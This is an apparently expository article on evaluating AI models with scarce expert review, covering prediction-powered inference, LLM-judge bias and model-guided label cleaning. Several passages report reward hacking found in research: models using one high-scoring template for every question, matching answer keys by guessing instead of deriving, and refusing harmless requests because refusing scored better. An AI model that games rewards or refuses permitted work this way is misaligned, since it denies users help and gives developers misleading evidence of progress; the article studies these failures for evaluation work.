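| Accuracy | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and a little weight on detail | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and preference | 68.1% | 54.4% |
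| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 45.7% |

A developer who looked only at supported claims would have chosen the model with the lowest win rate. Adding preference to the reward fixed this, but it also made the win rate less independent as evidence, because training had rewarded nearly the same thing. The researchers did use a different judge for the final test, and the original VeriScore rather than the faster version they had built for training. They didn't have people check the results, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer.

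*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training rewards with a more trusted check and finds the same problem in models that handle images as well as text. In several settings, answers whose reward had risen during training were more likely than answers in general to fail that check. Some models refused harmless requests because the reward made refusing safer than answering, while others used the same high-scoring template regardless of the question.

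Even a correct answer key can be misleading, because a model can match it using a bad method. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes models that solve science problems by guessing an answer and testing whether it fits, instead of deriving it. The paper conjectures that reinforcement learning encourages this by rewarding any final answer that matches the key, and suggests penalising bad methods during training. No controlled training experiment has yet confirmed the cause.

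Developers therefore need at least one measure that training never uses, like the hidden benchmarks in Anthropic's study. Even a hidden test loses value if developers keep checking repairs against it, because a useless repair will eventually pass by luck. New expert judgments avoid this problem, but they are expensive, so developers need to learn as much as possible from each one.

### Checking 400 answers instead of 100,000

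If a judge reads 100,000 answers from the repaired model and flags 8% as wrong, the 95% margin of error is only about 0.2 points because the sample is so large. But that margin accounts only for chance variation in the sample. If the judge tends to miss errors, having it read another 100,000 answers won't correct the estimate.

Experts could check a random sample instead, but a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines the two. Experts check a few of the answers that the judge has also scored, and the developer uses the difference to correct the judge's overall figure:

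estimated error rate = judge's rate on all answers + (experts' rate − judge's rate on the checked answers)

Suppose experts check 400 answers and find 38 errors (9.5%), while the judge flagged 32 of the same answers (8%). The experts' rate is 1.5 percentage points higher, so the estimate for all 100,000 answers is 8% + 1.5% = 9.5%.

The margin of error depends mainly on how often the judge and the experts disagree. Suppose the judge missed 13 of the errors and wrongly flagged 7 good answers. That makes 20 disagreements, or 5% of the sample. The 95% margin is

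1.96 × √(s²/n + t²/N)

where n is the number of checked answers and N the number the judge scored. The variance of the difference between the two verdicts, s², is about 0.050, and the variance of the judge's verdicts, t², is about 0.074. With n = 400 and N = 100,000, the margin is about 2.2 points. Using the expert verdicts alone, it would be

1.96 × √(0.095 × 0.905/400) ≈ 2.9 points

Without the judge, experts would have to check about 690 answers to get a 2.2-point margin of error. At two minutes per answer, checking 400 takes about 13 hours, and checking all 100,000 would take more than 3,300 hours.

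The method gives the right estimate on average even if the judge is biased, but an erratic judge makes the margin wider. A later version multiplies the judge's verdicts by a weight, so a poor judge counts for less. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight. In the example, the best weight is about 0.75, which reduces the margin to 2.1 points.

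In its basic form, the method requires the checked answers to be a random sample of the same kind of answers as the rest. Suppose the experts checked only the 32 flagged answers. They would find errors in 25 of them (78%), whereas the judge had marked all 32 as wrong (100%). The formula would then subtract 22 points from the judge's 8% error rate, giving an impossible −14%. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) relaxes this requirement by extending the method to model rankings in which people's earlier verdicts influence which models they compare next.

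The method also requires the experts' verdicts to be correct. Physicians often disagree about medical answers, so the method may estimate the error rate that a particular group of experts would report rather than the true error rate.

### How much work can the judge save?

If the judge scores far more answers than the experts do, the best weight makes each expert verdict worth

1/(1 − ρ²)

verdicts, where ρ is the correlation between the judge and the experts. In the example, ρ² is about 0.48, so each expert verdict does the work of about 1.9. Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4, and is too poor to use below 0.2. His software refuses to calculate anything from fewer than 15 expert labels.

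A much better judge would save many more expert labels, but developers of the strongest models may not have one. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if answers and verdicts are either right or wrong, and the judge is no more accurate than the tested model, no method of correcting for the judge's bias can reduce the number of expert labels by more than half. The reason is easiest to see with a judge that answers each question itself and flags any answer that differs from its own. When the two disagree, the judge is at least as likely to be wrong as the model. In experiments, the researchers saw larger reductions only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

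High agreement with experts doesn't rule out bias. A judge that agrees with experts on 95% of answers can still overstate or understate a model's error rate by up to five percentage points. The bias can differ between models, so the judge could rank two models wrongly even if their true error rates were nearly ten points apart.

LLM judges tend to favour longer and more confident answers, so when a developer compares a model before and after a repair, a repair that makes answers longer could raise the score without fixing anything. Arawjo warns researchers never to run statistical tests directly on a judge's scores. In one of his demonstrations, researchers combine several judges, confirm "substantial agreement" with two human raters, and still get a convincing result that is entirely false. In his simulations, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was almost perfect, for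 many measures of agreement on numeric scores.

The developer needs new expert verdicts after the repair, because training may have changed which errors the judge misses. If two separate estimates each have a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, the difference between them has a margin of about 3.1. So 400 expert verdicts for each version would not be enough to confirm a fall in the error rate from 9.5% to 7.5%, though the fall would be easier to confirm if both versions answered the same questions.

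### Sending reviewers to the suspicious cases

A random sample shows how common errors are, but it is a slow way to find and fix them. To clean up a test or a set of training examples, reviewers can start with the items that a model flags as suspicious.

Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, studied two collections that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. Two reviewers with training in logic checked 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS. Each reviewed half, then checked the other's half, and they discussed their disagreements until they agreed. They found that 42.5% of the FOLIO translations and 42% of the MALLS translations were wrong. (Some FOLIO items are stories of about six sentences, and a single wrong sentence makes the whole item wrong.)

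These errors had made models look worse than they were. On FOLIO, the measured accuracy of Gemma 4 31B rose from 50.9% to 74.2% after the corrections. The reviewers had also corrected the definitions of the logical symbols, which the model received with each question, so part of the increase may have come from clearer definitions.

The researchers then tested whether a model could guide the review. Gemma read each translation, labeled it right, wrong or uncertain, and proposed a replacement if it didn't accept the original. A reviewer would start with malformed outputs and uncertain cases, continue with those marked wrong, and end with the accepted ones. The collections reached 90% accuracy after the reviewer had checked about 20% of FOLIO and 5% of MALLS in this order. Reaching the same accuracy in random order, without Gemma's help, would have required checking 76% of either collection.

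This reviewer was simulated and never made a mistake, so a real one would probably need longer. Gemma also did much of the correcting. MALLS started at 58% accuracy, and fixing five of its 100 items could raise that to at most 63%, so at least 27 points of the improvement must have come from Gemma's own replacements. By the same reasoning, at least 12 points did on FOLIO.

Gemma accepted about half of the items, and more than 97% of those were right. But in a collection of 100,000 items, a 3% error rate in the accepted half would leave 1,500 errors that the reviewer would reach last, if at all. The method also depends on the model rarely rejecting correct translations, and Brunello and colleagues advise checking this on a small sample before using the method on new material.

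In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used models to find wrong labels in four datasets that record whether a text is consistent with its source. Four models, each with four different prompts, labelled 160 examples from each dataset. When their combined verdict differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing either label. They found that 6% to 21% of the original labels were wrong. Correcting these labels raised the models' measured performance by up to 15%.

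Between 28% and 62% of the disagreements between the models and the original labels turned out to be errors in the labels, depending on the collection. When the models were more than 95% confident, the share was over two thirds. A team with little expert time could therefore start with the most confident disagreements. But the experts reviewed only disagreements, so they couldn't find wrong labels that the models had also accepted. To catch those errors, experts also need to check a random sample of the unflagged items.

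### Writing the criteria once

Experts can also save time by judging kinds of answers instead of individual ones. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026) tested this on models' explanations of their answers in seven tasks, including predicting sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) and classifying exploding stars. To save experts' time, a language model first searched the literature and drafted a list of criteria for each task. Ten experts in medicine, cosmology and psychology then removed bad criteria, added missing ones and revised the lists until they agreed. One criterion for sepsis was that being over 65 raises the risk.

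GPT-5-mini then applied the criteria to new explanations. It split each explanation into claims, discarded irrelevant ones and grouped the rest by criterion. Each claim scored 1 if its group fully matched a criterion, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise, and the explanation's score was the average over all its claims. These criteria apply to any new case of the same task, unlike those in HealthBench, which physicians wrote for particular conversations.

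Besides their work on the list, the experts commented on the instructions for GPT-5-mini and reviewed 10 to 20 of its verdicts for each task. Medicine needed extra rounds because some criteria combine several symptoms. A separate check of 35 explanations found substantial agreement with GPT-5-mini, but the checkers were doctoral students in machine learning whom the experts had trained.

A high score doesn't mean the answer is right. Havaldar and colleagues found little correlation between how well explanations matched the criteria and how accurate the answers were. The score also averages only the claims the model makes, so an explanation that mentions only the patient's age could get full marks. If a developer used this score as a training reward, the model might learn to write explanations that sound like a doctor's without making better predictions.

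One advantage of written criteria is that a developer can reuse them when the experts are no longer available. *EuroExec* (2026), which tested models on decisions that business executives face, concludes that human evaluation is the best way to assess such open-ended work. But it warns that a different group of evaluators would give different scores, and that the benchmark becomes harder to extend to new models once the original experts have moved on.

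### Do people still have to read the failures?

Many developers think that people should read a model's outputs before automating anything. The hamel.dev guide *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) advises them to read and annotate 30 to 50 records of the model's work themselves. A language model can then propose groups of failures and sort new cases into them, but people should check the groups, the causes and every label used to test a judge.

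The guide gives examples of what automation can miss. If users complain about "lag", a model might classify the complaints as general performance problems, which hides that responses are slow. It might also group "app crashes after login" with "login takes too long", although they need different repairs. It might miss that a bug appears only when users paste data from Excel, which a person may notice.

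These examples are plausible, and they fit the vague summaries that language models wrote of GPT-4o's knowledge gaps. But they come from experience, not from an experiment comparing teams that read outputs with teams that don't. Reading 50 random records is also likely to miss rare failures. An automated search is much better at finding those, and people can then read what it finds.

The person reading the model's outputs doesn't always have to be a domain expert. Anyone can notice that an app is slow, and the developer who knows how the product works may be the best person to find out why. However, a pharmacist needs to read the outputs when the error could be a plausible but dangerous dose.

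### What is left for experts

Traditionally, experts find errors by reading answers one by one. Machines can do much of this work, and more of it where an outside check exists. Experts are harder to replace in deciding what counts as an error and in checking whether the automatic verdicts are right.

| Expert's role | What automation can do | What the expert still does |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | Run checks, search for failures and rank suspicious answers | Examine cases that the checks can't settle |
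| Setting standards | Draft criteria and apply them to new answers | Correct the criteria and decide which errors matter most |
| Auditing | Choose a random sample and calculate the margin of error | Judge the sample without seeing the automatic verdicts |

The audit sample must include unflagged answers, because only there can we find the errors the detector misses. The audit can't replace a separate search for dangerous mistakes that are too rare to appear in a few hundred answers.

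Setting standards also involves choices that data alone cannot settle. Suppose that in every 100,000 answers, a repair prevents ten dangerous recommendations but adds 300 needless warnings. An audit can measure both numbers. Pharmacists can explain how much harm each is likely to cause, including whether patients who see too many warnings will start to ignore them. Someone must still decide whether the trade is worthwhile, and patients may have as much right as experts to a say in that decision.
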